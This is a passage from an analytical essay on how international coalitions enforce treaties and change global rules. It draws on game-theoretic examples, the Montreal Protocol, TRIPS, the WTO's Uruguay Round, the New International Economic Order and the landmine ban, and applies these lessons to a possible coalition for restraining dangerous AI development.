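Much of that second figure comes from the tariff's unusual benefit to the countries that impose it. A large importer can push down the prices that foreign suppliers charge, so in the model the United States gains $36.7 billion a year from tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Nordhaus notes that most sanctions hurt both sides. For example, a government that stops selling chips costs its own chip companies revenue. A threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would hurt the side making it.

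The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposes amending international trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, and he warns that such a club could endanger the open trading system. Barrett has a related concern about legitimacy. A trade war may result if a few countries decide what everyone must do and how to punish those who refuse. He also expects a heavy penalty to affect the treaty's content, because governments that fear it may accept only weak obligations. Membership and compliance would then be high, but behaviour would hardly change.

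### Paying states to join

A coalition can also offer reluctant states what economists call side payments. With ten equal states, these payments alone cannot hold a larger coalition together. Five members have 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 to share, but any one of them could get 4 by leaving, so keeping all five would take 20. Ten members have 65 to share but would need 90. Barrett finds more generally that if a treaty has to rely on threats its members would really carry out, side payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation it can sustain.

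Nordhaus adds that payments give members something new to fight over. Suppose three regions together gain 300 from an agreement that needs a majority, and they plan to take 100 each. Two of them can propose taking 110 each and leaving the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the two more than 110, and the bargaining can continue without end.

Payments are more useful when states differ and the treaty already has a penalty. If restraint costs one of the ten states 8 instead of 3.5, joining has a net cost of 7 for that state. An exclusion cost of 3 is not enough to make it join, but adding a payment of a little over 4 is. The other nine can afford this because they gain a total of 9 from its restraint. They still have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the others did.

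### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer combined all of these methods. Refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams once contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974, scientists proposed that CFCs could destroy the upper-atmosphere ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, according to an OECD chronology. In 1985, governments opened a convention on the ozone layer for signature, and shortly afterwards the British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

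The convention set no limits on CFCs. The limits came with the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries negotiated in 1987, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The protocol's minimum participation clause required eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so the treaty could not take effect without most of the large users. It entered into force in 1989.

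To penalize countries for staying out of the treaty, the parties agreed not to trade with them in CFCs or products containing CFCs, though a country outside the treaty could escape the ban by showing that it met the same limits. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because the ban also served the members' own interests. Without it, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their output back to the members. Negotiators later disagreed about whether widening membership or keeping industry from moving had been the more important purpose. The parties also considered banning trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided this was impractical. Barrett reports that, as of 2008, they had never had to impose the trade restrictions.

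Developing countries had the same final targets as rich ones, but the protocol gave them ten more years to meet them. *Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic study, describes this grace period as a source of instability. In 1990 the parties added a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Each rich country's share is set by the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, and the fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. The study argues that developing countries could have bargained for more. Barrett thinks the payments shifted the problem of cooperation to rich countries, which now had to make sure that they all paid, as well as cut their own emissions.

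The cuts are permanent, and the parties often tightened them. They had amended or adjusted the treaty seven times by 1998. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it, and developing countries were due to finish phasing out CFCs by 2010. But by 1996 Russia was arguably in breach of its duties on production, trade, reporting and payments, and more recent studies suggest that some countries have produced banned substances again.

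CFCs also warm the planet, and Barrett cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

Some researchers attribute this success less to the treaty's design than to the chemicals it regulated. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, points out that reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available. Most countries expected the benefits of action to exceed the costs, and some influential states had reason to act even alone. In the ten-state example, this would be like reducing the cost of restraint from 3.5 to 0.8. Each state would then gain 0.2 by restraining itself even if no other state did, so a treaty would have little free riding to prevent.

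Barrett agrees that substitutes were fairly cheap, that the harm from skin cancer was large, and that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell their replacements. But he says the problem looks easy only in hindsight.

The American aerosol ban of 1978 supports the rival explanation, since no treaty required it. That explanation accounts less well for China and India, which joined only after rich countries had agreed to pay. Most likely, low costs gave the treaty a large first group of members, and the trade ban and the fund then helped make it universal. A single case cannot show how much the ban and the fund each contributed, because developing countries faced the ban and could use the fund at about the same time. An AI coalition would lack cheap substitutes at the start, unless safer systems become nearly as useful as the most capable ones. It would be closer to Nordhaus's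 $100 case, in which restraint is expensive and a moderate penalty is not enough.

### The record of other treaties

Several proposed AI treaties use the same devices, so it matters whether the devices work outside a few famous cases. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the largest review of the evidence. According to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, the ten-year project searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. The team then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

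Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that showed potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective. Where treaties did have an effect, it seemed to come through socialisation and shared norms rather than slower legal processes.

The finding on enforcement fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. States choose which treaties to join and which to give enforcement powers, so treaties with such powers may differ from the rest in other ways. Barrett points out, for example, that trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a country harmed by a breach can retaliate against the one responsible. In 2003 the European Union was about to impose tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as Florida citrus fruit, because the United States had kept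 steel tariffs that broke World Trade Organization rules. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began. But no state can deny one country alone the benefits of a safer climate or a lower risk from AI. Trade treaties may therefore succeed because of their subject as much as their enforcement.

"Enforcement" can also cover very different measures. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 plan for a similar review, lists "naming and shaming" alongside fines and legal penalties. If the 2022 review used the term as broadly, its finding isn't specific to trade bans. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, write only that enforcement "could" make other treaties more effective. And 224 studies can cover only a small part of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

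### How large a coalition should be

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that rational players will form a coalition just large enough to win if the winners divide only what the losers lose and everyone knows how many votes it takes to win. For example, if ten legislators decide by majority vote how to divide 60, six of them can take 10 each, while the members of a coalition of all ten would get 6 each. Riker expected larger coalitions mainly when players were unsure how many supporters they needed.

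Restraint works the opposite way, because each new member adds 1 to what every other state gets. A coalition that wants less dangerous AI should therefore welcome every state that will really restrain itself. But the number of votes still matters where a vote can bind the minority. A group that wanted a stricter aviation standard would need only two-thirds of the International Civil Aviation Organization's council. A new treaty binds only the states that join it, so its supporters have to seek much wider membership.

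Riker's logic can apply again when a coalition's members profit from excluding others. In Nordhaus's example, the United States gains from tariffs on outsiders and would lose this gain if every country joined. A group that shares scarce chips among its members has a similar reason to remain small.

A coalition can also give up too much to get every country to join. By 2008 all but four countries had joined the UN's framework convention on climate change. Compliance was perfect, according to Barrett, but the convention did not require any country to reduce emissions.

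### When two states can undo the work of the rest

So far, it hasn't mattered which four states take part. Now suppose that restraint benefits no one unless two particular states take part. These two are blocking states, meaning that the rule cannot have its intended effect without their consent or compliance.

If the two refuse, the other eight gain nothing by restraining themselves. If all eight did so, each would lose 3.5, for a total of 28. Excluding outsiders would no longer make joining worthwhile either. A state would lose 3 by staying out and 3.5 by joining, because its own restraint no longer brings it 1. A harsher penalty could force all eight to join, but their restraint would still bring them no benefit.

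The two are in a different position. If both show restraint along with at least two others, neither can free ride, because the benefit ends for everyone as soon as either stops. Each therefore has a reason to continue, provided that it values safety as much as the others do and trusts its counterpart to show restraint. If one of the two expects to win the race, it may not want the agreement at all, and the eight would need some leverage over it.

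How far this applies to AI depends on the risk. Schelling contrasts whaling with a lighthouse. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, the other whalers won't benefit from limiting their own catch, however many of them do so. A lighthouse needs only enough contributors to cover its cost, even if other ships use it for free. Shared research on AI safety is more like the lighthouse, since eight states could pay for it and benefit from it, while a limit on the most powerful training runs is more like whaling, because two countries hold most of the computing power.

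A treaty can protect the eight by naming the two states in its minimum participation clause, so that nobody has to restrain themselves until both have ratified. This also lets either of the two block the treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify, and nearly three decades later it was still not in force.

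## Four routes to new rules

A coalition that holds together still needs a way to turn its demands into rules. It can reform the existing institution from inside, move the issue to a friendlier forum, found a rival organization, or go ahead without those who refuse and make staying out worse for them than joining. Coalitions often try one of these routes after another has failed.

### Reform from inside

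In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organization that serves them badly by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and pressing for improvement, which he called voice. Exit can weaken voice because the members who care most may leave first, but leaders also pay more attention to a member who might leave. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, cite the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who applied this to treaties and pointed out that a state can gain additional voice by withdrawing or threatening to withdraw.

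A coalition can try to change an institution's rules through the institution's own procedures, for example by proposing an amendment or a new reading of an old text. If it loses, it can threaten to withhold money, stop carrying out the institution's decisions or leave. The other members then decide whether they would rather accept the change or risk losing the coalition's cooperation. The coalition therefore needs either enough votes or a threat that the other members believe.

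The UN Security Council's sanctions on terrorism suspects show how little voice may achieve without such a threat. The Council required every UN member to freeze the assets of listed people linked to Al-Qaida or the Taliban. In the weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, it added close to 100 names. In 2002, Sweden tried to get three of its citizens removed from the list, but three permanent members of the Council blocked the request, so Sweden had to negotiate separately with the United States. In 2005, Denmark proposed an ombudsperson to hear appeals, but few people in the UN system believed the Council would ever agree, according to Morse and Keohane's interviews.

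Pressure eventually came from the European Union's courts, where Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi national on the list, had sued. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions to him. If the court kept ruling this way, 27 countries would be unable to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council created the ombudsperson in 2009 and, after a second adverse judgment, changed the removal procedure in 2011. Until then, a name came off the list only if every member of the sanctions committee agreed. Under the new procedure, a name that the ombudsperson recommended removing came off unless every member agreed to keep it. By 2013, 26 people had left the list through this process, and the committee had denied only three requests.

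Morse and Keohane classify the episode as a contest between institutions, because the pressure came from a court outside the UN. But the Council made the change itself, under its own procedures, once there was a real prospect that European states would not comply.

Some institutions change their rules under pressure more easily than others. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy compared the World Bank with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments designed both at the same conference in 1944, with nearly the same members and similar voting rules. A country that wants a loan for a dam can ask a regional development bank, another government or a private lender instead of the World Bank, but a country in a currency crisis has few alternatives to the IMF. Lipscy argued that this competition gives the World Bank more reason to satisfy its rising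 members, and he found that it adjusted Japan's share of the votes to the country's economic growth faster than the IMF did.

Reform from inside usually fails because the members who would lose from it can block it. In 2010, the IMF's members agreed to shift votes towards China and other growing economies. The reform needed 85 percent of the votes and the United States held about 17 percent, so it could not take effect until Congress approved it in December 2015.

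### Moving to a friendlier forum

The second route is what Laurence Helfer named regime shifting. A coalition finds another forum whose mandate can cover the issue and whose members or voting rules are more favourable. It gets new norms adopted there, then uses them to challenge the original institution or take over some of its authority. The coalition also needs a way to bring those norms back to wherever the binding rules are set.

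Rich countries used regime shifting to create the modern rules on patents. In the late 1970s, American companies sought stronger protection for their inventions in developing countries through the World Intellectual Property Organization. Each country has one vote there, and the majority wanted lower standards for poorer countries. The US government and its allies therefore took the issue to the trade negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Morse and Keohane write that developing countries expected those talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods, and agreed to the move partly because they feared exclusion from the new trading system. The talks produced the 1994 TRIPS agreement, which set minimum standards for intellectual property, including patents on medicines, and allowed governments to enforce them through trade disputes.

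Many developing countries soon regretted accepting TRIPS. They complained that its rules ignored local conditions and endangered their access to information, knowledge and essential medicines, as *Currents and Crosscurrents* recounts. *Regime Shifting* (Helfer 2004) describes how they then used the same method against the agreement. They took intellectual property to four other fields of international law: biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights. The institutions in these fields were closer to their interests, and the countries used them to question the established rules and develop new ones.

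Medicines for AIDS were the most urgent case. Around 2000, a year's treatment with patented drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient, and in early 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for about $350. In 1999, the World Health Assembly had urged governments to put public health first in their policies on medicines. In April 2001, the UN Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution that treated access to medicines in a pandemic as part of the right to health. That month, 39 pharmaceutical companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law meant to make medicines cheaper.

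African governments then brought the argument back to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the GATT's successor. At its conference in Doha in November 2001, ministers declared that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health. They also confirmed that a government may license a producer to make a patented medicine without the patent holder's consent, may choose the grounds for doing so, and may decide what counts as a national emergency.

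It is hard to say how much of this came from the change of forum. The gap in prices and the campaigners who publicised it would have put pressure on rich countries anyway. A few weeks before Doha, after anthrax attacks by mail in the United States, the United States and Canada themselves considered overriding the patent on an antibiotic. The WTO also decides by consensus, so rich countries needed developing countries' consent to start a new round of trade talks. The friendlier forums probably gave developing countries a respectable legal argument, and the consensus rule gave them the power to insist on it.

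The gains were also narrower than they first looked. The declaration left open how a country without drug factories could use its right to license a producer. In 2003, WTO members agreed on a procedure for exporting generic medicines to such countries, but for more than a decade the only shipments under it were of an AIDS drug from a Canadian company to Rwanda.

When regime shifting fails, it is usually because opponents change forums too. After TRIPS, the United States negotiated stricter intellectual property protection with one country at a time. *Back to Bilateralism?* argues that these deals rolled back gains that developing countries had made in TRIPS itself. Developing countries can together outvote the United States in a UN body, but each has much less bargaining power when it negotiates alone with the United States.

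### Founding a rival organization

Morse and Keohane use the term contested multilateralism when a coalition dissatisfied with one international institution works through another whose rules conflict with the first's or significantly modify them. If the coalition has to create the second institution, they call it competitive regime creation. In global health, for example, donor governments, private foundations and international organizations challenged the World Health Organization's monopoly of authority by setting up a separate fund to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

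The founders of a new institution write a mandate and voting rules that suit them, and may admit only states with similar preferences. They then offer members something the old institution provides badly or on terms those members dislike. If members begin to use the new institution, the founders can rely on it or use it to bargain with the old one. This requires money, staff and usually at least one state with substantial resources.

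If institutions always gave way to coalitions that could really leave, such rivals would be rare. Morse and Keohane offer two explanations for why an institution may not give way. The other members may mistake a real threat for a bluff, because states without an alternative have a reason to pretend they have one. Or the others may believe the threat, but a state or an official who would lose by the change may be able to block it.

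President Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, with headquarters in Beijing, in October 2013, after older institutions had been slow to give China more influence. China had the world's second-largest economy but less than half as many votes as either Japan or the United States in the Asian Development Bank, and the IMF reform was stuck in Congress. The United States urged its allies not to join the new bank, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members and $100 billion in capital, most of it pledged. China held more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which need three-quarters.

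Lipscy's argument helps explain why China chose a development bank. A new lender for roads and power stations can start with a few projects, whereas a rival to the IMF would need enough money to rescue whole economies. The new bank lends on broadly conventional terms and financed many of its early projects jointly with the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank. China gained much more control over who makes decisions than over the rules of development lending, so the bank is a borderline case under Morse and Keohane's definition.

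Congress approved the IMF reform a few weeks before the bank opened. But IMF members had agreed on the reform long before Xi proposed the bank, and the US administration had been asking Congress to approve it for years, so the timing is weak evidence that the approval was a concession to the rival.

More often, the founders of a rival cannot offer enough to draw business away from the old institution. China has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which faces this problem. Weak states in particular may manage only a symbolic challenge. Morse and Keohane give an example in which the challenger was an existing institution, the UN General Assembly. In 1976, the IMF approved three loans to apartheid South Africa, and the Assembly passed a resolution of disapproval that had no prospect of stopping them. Morse and Keohane think the resolution may still have contributed to a slow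 change of opinion in developed countries, which ended in restrictions on such loans.

### Going ahead without the unwilling

Some states are strong enough to adopt new rules among themselves and let the others decide whether to follow. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this go-it-alone power in *Ruling the World* (2000). Once the leading states act, outsiders can join or stay out, but they can no longer keep the old situation. Gruber's examples include Mexico's entry into the North American Free Trade Agreement. He argued that Mexico's leaders would have preferred the situation before Canada and the United States made their own free trade agreement in 1988, and that they sought to join because that option was gone.

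The leading states must gain from the new rules even if no other state follows their lead, and they must control something that outsiders need. The states that banned landmines in 1997 went ahead without the largest military powers but had nothing to withhold from them.

The United States and the European Community had a great deal to withhold when they closed the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. The GATT rested on most-favoured-nation treatment, under which each member gives every other member the best tariff terms it gives anyone. Most developing countries could so export on good terms without opening their own markets much. Rich countries had already tried to change this in the 1970s with separate codes. According to the legal scholar Nicolas Lamp, they limited the codes' benefits to signatories to press developing countries to sign.

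Under the GATT's rules, the United States and the European Community could not impose the new agreements on intellectual property, services and other subjects. Amendments needed the acceptance of two-thirds of the members and bound only those who accepted them, and a change to the most-favoured-nation clause needed every member's consent. Raghavan (1990) reported from Geneva, in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, that many developing countries took little part in the talks on new subjects and that some of their diplomats said privately they would not sign the results.

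Raghavan had seen informal papers in which the two powers proposed ways to prevent this. The American paper suggested a successor agreement that would combine the old rules with the new. The European paper proposed a single protocol under which countries could accept any part only if they accepted nearly all of it. The Europeans thought it unwise to leave the GATT at that stage, but they wrote that if too few countries accepted the results, they could reconsider withdrawal and use it as "leverage".

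In 1991, the two agreed on a plan that their negotiators called "the power play", described in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg 2009). They would withdraw from the original GATT of 1947 and sign a new one, identical in substance but legally separate. Their withdrawal would end their promise of most-favoured-nation treatment to the rest of the world. They would renew the promise only to countries that accepted all of the WTO's multilateral agreements, including several that most developing countries had previously refused. A country that wanted to keep its old terms of access to the world's two largest markets therefore had to accept TRIPS. Steinberg (1995) judged, in *Transatlantic Cooperation In Managing The World Trading System*, that no GATT member could do without that access.

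The WTO still made decisions by consensus. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) calls this "organized hypocrisy". Steinberg found that trade rounds began with bargaining that treated states as formally equal, but by the end, states with larger markets had more influence.

Neither power could easily have done this alone. The United States produced about 65 percent of GATT members' combined output in the early years but less than 40 percent by 1973, when the European Community's share had passed 20 percent. The leading coalition therefore had to hold together, but each partner was tempted to make its own deals. In a 1995 dispute over cars, for instance, the Europeans infuriated the Americans by reaching a separate arrangement with Japan.

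Success can also make the method hard to repeat. Since the 1990s, both powers have signed many bilateral and regional trade agreements, partly to put pressure on the countries they left out. Steinberg points out that these agreements contain their own most-favoured-nation promises, so the partners would keep their access even if the two powers left the WTO. The power play had brought developing countries into the WTO on American and European terms, but they then learned to act together. A group that agrees on only one issue is easy to split, because a rich country can offer one member a better deal on something else. In the next round of talks, which began at Doha, developing countries combined many issues into common positions and repeatedly vetoed American and European proposals.

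### Can joining leave a state worse off?

Gruber argues that a state may join new rules voluntarily and still be worse off than before the rules existed. Suppose A and B are large markets and C is a small exporter. The numbers are what each state gets.

| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules for all three | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New rules for A and B, C outside | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| New rules for all three | 7 | 7 | 3 |

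A and B go ahead because each gets 6 instead of 5 even if C refuses. C then joins because it gets 3 inside and only 1 outside. Joining is C's best choice, but it still leaves C 2 worse off than under the old rules, so the claim is logically sound. The total has risen from 15 to 17, so A and B could compensate C in full and still gain, but they don't need to because C will join anyway.

The new rules do not have to increase the total. If A and B each got 5.2 on their own and 5.5 with C, they would still go ahead and C would still join, although the total would fall from 15 to 14. But if A and B got only 4 each without C, going ahead alone would hurt them. If C recognised that their threat to do so was a bluff, it could refuse to join, and everyone would keep 5.

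A fourth state, D, in the same position as C, would give C another option. Suppose the two would get 3.5 each if they both stayed outside and traded with each other, compared with 3 each if they both joined. They would do better to refuse together. But if C suspects that D will join, it has to join too, or be left outside alone with 1. Developing countries faced roughly this problem at the end of the Uruguay Round, when they had no common position.

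It is harder to establish whether the Uruguay Round left them worse off. Steinberg concludes only that outcomes of power-based bargaining "may not be Pareto-improving", meaning that some states may have lost. These countries had been free to export without opening their own markets. They gave up that freedom, and many took on costly patent rules. But their old position might not have lasted. In the 1970s and 1980s, a government that lost a GATT dispute could block the ruling, and the United States responded with a domestic law, Section 301, that let the president impose trade sanctions on his own authority. If continued American pressure would have cut C's 5 to 2, joining at 3 was a gain. Gruber's claim always depends on what would have happened if nobody had changed the rules.

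In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance accepts that Gruber explains why states join institutions even when power considerations suggest they should not, but disagrees with Gruber's wider account of why international institutions have multiplied and grown stronger.

For a coalition on AI, the example implies that wide membership is weak evidence that a treaty benefits its members. The threat of exclusion can also serve everyone, as in the ten-state example, where it led every state to accept a rule whose benefits to each outweighed its burdens.

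### How the old rules change

New rules rarely replace old ones in a single step. Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that slow, piecemeal changes can matter as much as sudden ones, and distinguish four kinds of gradual change.

| Kind of change | What happens to the rules | Route that tends to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | Going ahead without the unwilling |
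| Layering | New rules appear beside or on top of the old ones | Founding a rival; amendment from inside |
| Conversion | The text stays, but people use it for a new purpose | Reinterpretation from inside, often with arguments from another forum |
| Drift | The text stays while circumstances change, so its effect changes | None; it tends to follow when reform fails |

Mahoney and Thelen expect the kind of change to depend on how easily defenders of the old rules can block a new text and how much room the old text leaves for interpretation. Displacement is likely where the defenders are weak and the text is clear. The most important clause of the GATT of 1947 could change only by unanimous consent, but the power play made that protection useless by moving the two largest markets to another treaty. Where defenders can block a new text and the old one is clear, reformers tend to add new rules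 around it, as China did with its bank. Conversion needs an ambiguous text and defenders too weak to stop a new reading. The Doha Declaration came close to conversion, because it changed how governments could use TRIPS without amending it.

Through drift, a coalition can change the effect of existing rules by blocking an update, without having to win support for new ones. For example, as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, a dangerous model may fall below the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act unless the European Commission uses its power to change the threshold. A company that wanted weaker rules could get them by delaying that revision.

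### Choosing a route

Votes are the easiest resource to get, but they help only where a decision is binding. Developing countries had a majority in the World Intellectual Property Organization and could stop stricter patent rules there, but they could not stop rich countries from writing those rules elsewhere. Similarly, a majority of governments in the UN General Assembly could call for limits on AI training, but no developer would have to obey. A coalition with votes in a weak body can use that body to develop norms and legal arguments, but it also needs a way to get them into rules that bind developers, whether those are set by another body or by national law.

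Outside options matter more when a coalition has fewer votes. A coalition that can credibly threaten to go elsewhere may get reform without leaving, while one with no alternative will probably have to accept the existing rules. How useful an alternative is also depends on the problem. A second development bank is useful even if the first carries on as before, but a second agreement on AI training would be much less useful if the largest developers stayed under the first.

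Going ahead without the unwilling depends on controlling something they need, such as a market or a scarce component. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects any new international order to come from middle powers, regional institutions, or networks of officials, companies and campaigners, alone or in combination. Few of these could withhold anything comparable to the American and European markets of 1994. They would have to combine what they control and accept the losses from withholding it before separate deals guaranteed the unwilling the same access.

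## Why campaigns for new rules succeed or fail

Coalitions that chose similar routes to new rules have had very different results. Three campaigns are well documented: one to rewrite the rules of the world economy in the 1970s, one to ban landmines in the 1990s and one to ban nuclear weapons in the 2010s. Each won over a majority of the world's governments, but only the landmine campaign clearly changed what many of them did. Political scientists have several explanations of why international regimes change, and these campaigns offer a rough test of them.

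### What the explanations predict

In *Regime dynamics*, Oran Young (1982) sorts regimes into three kinds of order by how they arise. In a spontaneous order, rules grow out of many separate decisions and nobody designs them. In a negotiated order, the participants bargain over terms and consent to them. In an imposed order, a dominant state or group gets the rest to conform.

Young also named three pressures that can transform an existing regime: contradictions within it, shifts in the balance of power behind it, and outside forces such as a new technology. If so, a campaign should do best when one of these pressures has already weakened the old rules, but the same pressures can later undo what it wins. Young's *Institutional Dynamics* (2010), a study of environmental regimes, found that some regimes start strong and then decline, while others are ineffective at first and succeed later. Whether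 a campaign counts as a success may therefore depend on when it is judged.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye offered four models of how international rules change. In the economic process model, trade and technology make the old rules outdated, and governments adapt them because a breakdown would do too much economic damage. In the overall power model, the strongest states write the rules, so a coalition of weaker states should fail unless the ranking of states changes. In the issue structure model, each field has its own ranking of states. Oil exporters could rewrite the rules for oil, for example, but their strength in oil would give them little power over shipping or money. In the international organization model, voting rules and established institutions give states influence that their wealth and armies would not, so weak states can win where they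 have the votes. Keohane and Nye applied the models to the history of money and the oceans since 1920 and concluded that no single model explained all of it.

Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink paid more attention to persuasion. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), they described a three-stage life cycle for norms. First, committed people, or "norm entrepreneurs", usually backed by an organization, try to persuade governments that some practice is wrong. If they persuade enough governments, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, as other states follow to conform, look legitimate or think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

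Women's suffrage is one of their main examples. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had done it without strong pressure from suffrage organizations at home, but many countries that did so later faced no such pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggested that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point, where a cascade starts, before about a third of all states have adopted it, and that it also matters which states these are. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Unlike the overall power model, this account allows weaker states to win without the strongest one, provided that enough of the critical states join.

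### The New International Economic Order

By the early 1970s, most former colonies were independent but had little influence over the rules of trade and finance. Many depended on exports of raw materials whose prices rose and fell sharply. Developing countries had formed a bloc, the Group of 77, in 1964. It held a majority in the UN General Assembly, but rich countries could ignore the resolutions it passed.

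Western governments found it harder to ignore oil. Between October 1973 and January 1974, OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, raised the official price of a barrel from about $3 to $11.65, and Arab producers stopped deliveries to the United States and some of its allies. Western governments wanted to negotiate about energy, but Algeria's president, Houari Boumediene, instead asked for a special session of the UN General Assembly on raw materials and development.

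On 1 May 1974, the session adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of a New International Economic Order without a vote, although the United States and several other countries stated reservations. The declaration and its programme of action called for better prices for raw materials, easier access to rich countries' markets and technology, control over multinational companies, and more influence in the IMF. These demands were an attempt to use what Krasner called meta-power.

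The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States followed on 12 December 1974, passing by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. Belgium, Denmark, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany voted against it. Canada, France, Italy and Japan were among those that abstained. The charter passed by a wide margin, but the countries that didn't vote for it controlled most of the capital and technology it covered.

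The charter said that a state could nationalise foreign property and settle the compensation under its own laws. In 1977, René-Jean Dupuy arbitrated a dispute between Libya and two American oil companies whose concessions Libya had nationalised. After examining who had voted for the charter, he declined to treat this provision as law because the industrialised market economies had not accepted it. He relied instead on a milder 1962 resolution that many of them had supported.

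Negotiations to carry out the programme had some success. A UN shipping code of 1974 reserved part of the cargo on scheduled routes for the fleets of the countries at each end, and the trade concessions that Krasner discussed became permanent in 1979. The main proposal was a $6 billion fund that would buy raw materials when prices fell and sell them when prices rose. In 1980, governments settled for a fund of about $750 million, including $400 million for steadying prices. The agreement did not take effect until 1989.

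Meanwhile, rich countries had formed their own coalition. In November 1974, sixteen of them founded the International Energy Agency, whose members promised to keep oil stocks and share supplies in an emergency. A year later, the leaders of six rich countries held the first of the summits that became the G7.

The developing countries were also divided. Most imported oil, and the price rise hurt them badly. They supported OPEC partly because OPEC's members gave them aid and might use their leverage for the whole bloc. But in February 1975, 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific countries signed the Lomé Convention with the European Community, which gave them easier access to European markets and payments when their export earnings fell. Equal treatment for all developing countries would have removed the advantage this gave them over the others.

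Exporters of other materials lacked OPEC's power. Copper exporters tried jointly to support the price of copper, but it fell by more than half in 1974 as demand dropped. OPEC's power later faded as rich countries saved energy and found oil elsewhere. Its share of world oil production fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third by 1985.

At a summit in Cancún in October 1981, US President Ronald Reagan refused to let UN negotiations override the IMF and the World Bank, and the comprehensive talks that developing countries wanted never began. Many developing countries had borrowed from Western banks at variable interest rates, and their payments rose steeply when the US Federal Reserve raised rates to stop inflation. The debt crisis began in August 1982, when Mexico announced that it could not pay. Many other countries followed.

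The creditor banks coordinated with each other but negotiated with one debtor at a time. In June 1984, eleven Latin American debtors met in Cartagena, Colombia, and asked for easier terms, but did not agree to jointly stop paying. The IMF loans that kept each country solvent usually required cuts in public spending, and later often privatisation and lower trade barriers. Governments that had claimed the right to control foreign capital in 1974 began competing to attract it.

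A related campaign over the deep seabed produced a treaty, but opponents later got its rules changed. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea created an international authority to manage seabed mining for everyone's benefit and obliged mining companies to share technology. Governments adopted it by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, but the United States voted against it and most industrialised countries did not join. In 1994, governments rewrote the mining rules and dropped the duty to share technology. This brought in most industrialised countries, but the United States has never joined.

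The General Assembly still passes resolutions entitled "Towards a New International Economic Order", with the United States and most European states voting against them.

### The landmine ban

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, and can stay dangerous for decades. A UN convention on conventional weapons had regulated mines since the early 1980s. Its members decided by consensus, and when they revised the rules in May 1996, they stopped well short of a ban.

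The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which a few charities and human rights groups had started in 1992, wanted a complete ban, as did a group of mostly middle-sized states that included Austria, Belgium, Canada, Norway and South Africa. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty they had not yet negotiated.

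The organisers of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines made it hard for opponents to weaken it from inside. A government had to endorse the aim of a total ban before it could take full part in the final talks, held in Oslo in September 1997, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes there. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for the Korean peninsula and a delay of up to nine years. The other governments had to choose between a strict rule without the United States and a looser one with it. They refused the changes, and the United States did not sign.

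The campaigners against landmines had nothing to withhold from a government that refused a ban, so they relied on evidence and publicity. War surgeons described the injuries. The Red Cross published a study in which military officers doubted that mines had made much difference in past wars. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a minefield in Angola in front of cameras. It also helped that few armies considered mines decisive, and that Britain and France, which had both made them, changed sides in 1997.

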